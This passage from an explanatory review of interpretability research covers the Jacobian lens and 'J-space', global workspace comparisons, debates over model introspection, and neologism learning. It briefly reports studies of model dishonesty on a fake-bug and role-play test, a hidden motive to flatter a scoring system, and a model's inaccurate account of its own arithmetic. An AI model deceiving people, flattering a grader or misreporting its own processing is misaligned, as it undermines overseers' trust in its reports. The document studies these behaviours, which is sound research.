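The lens also showed more words such as "ethical" and "truth" before the model began its answer. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's dishonesty score on the fake-bug test returned to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. The evidence from the role-play test is weaker. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's to 0.48. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of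 the improvement must have come from something other than those directions.

This is evidence against the view that explanations mainly change what a model says about itself. The written reflections changed the model's behaviour on tasks where it wrote no reflections, and on one test most of the change depended on particular internal directions. However, the same model had written the reflections, so it already had the concepts, and training made them more active in situations where they applied. The experiment did not test whether explanations from experts would crowd out a concept that the experts lack.

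### A comparison with the human brain

Gurnee and colleagues named the J-space's role after global workspace theory, a theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness, and people become aware of the small amount of information that the brain makes available to all of those processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, call the discovery of a similar structure in Claude a landmark. Anthropic had invited their commentary, and several of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments came out of exchanges with them.

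They list many parallels, including limited capacity and the division between flexible reasoning and routine processing, but also important differences. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of past events, and none of the brain's continuous self-driven activity. The J-space also uses the same neurons as the rest of the network's processing, while their theory predicts specialised neurons. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness as their theory defines it, but urge caution in comparing Claude with a human mind. Anthropic does not claim to know whether Claude feels anything.

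The lens can show about 25 active words, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of these words were different aspects of one idea, and later tests supported this. After Claude read the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, it showed only one or two at a time in any one layer. A concept without a name might similarly appear as a group of related words, and a person would have to work out what they had in common.

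Dehaene and Naccache also doubt that everything a model reports about itself is accurate. They cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. People make the same kind of mistake. In choice blindness experiments, participants often fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose.

### Whether explaining oneself is introspection

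Li and colleagues found that models learn to explain themselves better than other models learn to explain them, and attributed this to privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the advantage comes from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection, because a model already works with activations in its own format, while any other model has to learn to convert them first.

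Singh and colleagues make this argument briefly and do not test it. It fits Li and colleagues' finding that a closely related model described features equally well, but it doesn't explain the results of the test with hints, where the explainers read only text. For results like those, Singh and colleagues point to self-simulation, in which a model works out what it would answer and reports the result. Self-simulation uses information that outsiders lack, but it doesn't require the model to have a separate ability to inspect its own processing.

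They reserve the word "introspection" for reports that depend on internal states nobody could infer from the input, and that come from a representation of another representation. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size might be right nearly every time, but it would be detecting their size without representing them as its own.

Their experiments show how easily a test can miss this distinction. In earlier research at Anthropic, Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept's direction to their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often detect the real injections, but they also classified many of these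 prompts as injections. When the researchers added a separate answer option for prompts that tried to manipulate the model, neither model could reliably distinguish those prompts from injections. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The Claude models were not available for the new test, so it is unknown whether they would have done better.

In Gurnee and colleagues' version of the test, Claude had to name the injected concept as well as notice something odd. When they added the "lightning" direction while Claude was reading the question, Claude identified the injected thought as lightning, and it named the right concept in most trials. The lens defines that direction by its tendency to produce the word "lightning", which makes the result less surprising. However, the word appeared in Claude's reply only where it reported the thought.

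Researchers can learn from a report that reliably follows a model's activations, however the model produces it, so discovery may not require the model to introspect in the strong sense. But they need to know that the information came from the activations and not just from the input.

### Coining words for machine concepts

In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people need new words to understand AI systems, because existing words fit machine concepts badly. In later experiments on "neologism learning", researchers added a word for a concept to a language model's vocabulary and used examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent the word. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, the word had to draw on concepts the model already had.

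In the two-sign case, researchers might notice a feature that is active in a group of scans and train the made-up word "velp" on those scans. They could then ask the model which new scans are velp and what the word means. If it answered "a slightly wide optic disc", they could measure the discs to check. They could also replace the word with its definition in their prompts and see whether the model still sorted the scans the same way.

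If no definition worked, people could still use the word to refer to the concept while they studied examples, much as the chess grandmasters studied examples without any names. If the model learned to output the word as well as read it, the word could also add a direction to the Jacobian lens. Researchers could then see when the concept became active during other tasks.

A new word cannot be used to find a concept, because someone must first choose the examples used to train it. If they rely on familiar categories, the word will probably stand for a familiar concept. For an unfamiliar concept, the examples would have to come from another method, such as a sparse autoencoder or Schut and colleagues' search for concepts in AlphaZero. The model's definition of the word could also be as unreliable as its other descriptions of itself.

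### Tests without a familiar name

The tests of activation oracles and natural language autoencoders described earlier all used hidden information that people already have a name for, such as a secret word, a writer's first language or a motive for flattering a scoring system. None of them checked whether the tool would report a planted regularity that people have no name for, though three other experiments come close.

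In one study, Singh and colleagues re-examined a claim that models can report on their own activations. Earlier researchers had divided short texts into two groups according to a direction in a model's activations, shown the model examples from each group, and asked it to classify new ones. The direction tracked whether an action was unethical, so the model could succeed by judging the text instead of examining its activations. Singh and colleagues made the direction arbitrary by shuffling the ethical labels before finding it. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group. Its activations still contained the information needed to classify the texts, but the model could not learn to report it from the examples. This doesn't show that a concept without a name would be equally hard to report, because the model may not use an arbitrary direction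 in its own calculations.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Singh and colleagues also describe, planted preferences that did affect the model's choices. They trained two OpenAI models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between apartments that differed in five ways. Random weights determined how much each person cared about each difference, and the training data showed the choices but never the weights. When the models were asked for the weights, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights driving their choices. For models without this training, the correlations were near zero. This is encouraging because nobody has a word for an arbitrary combination of five preferences. But the question listed the five differences, so the models had only to supply the numbers, whereas a doctor who could list *b* among the possible signs would already have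 made most of the discovery.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested the third experiment to test whether Claude needs the J-space to connect events separated in time. The Anthropic team gave Claude sequences that followed an arbitrary rule, for example that "river" comes last whenever "violin" comes first. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. The rule was new and had no name, though both words in it were familiar. The experiment tested Claude's ability to use the rule and did not check whether a tool could describe it.

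A fuller test would train a model on images whose outcome depends on an unfamiliar pattern, then alter the pattern to confirm that the model uses it. Each tool would describe what the model had learned, without choosing from a list of possible answers. People who had seen only the description would then sort new images, and their accuracy would be the tool's score. A clumsy phrase or a made-up word with a good definition would earn credit as long as people could use it, but a private code they couldn't understand would not, even though a reconstruction score can reward such a code.
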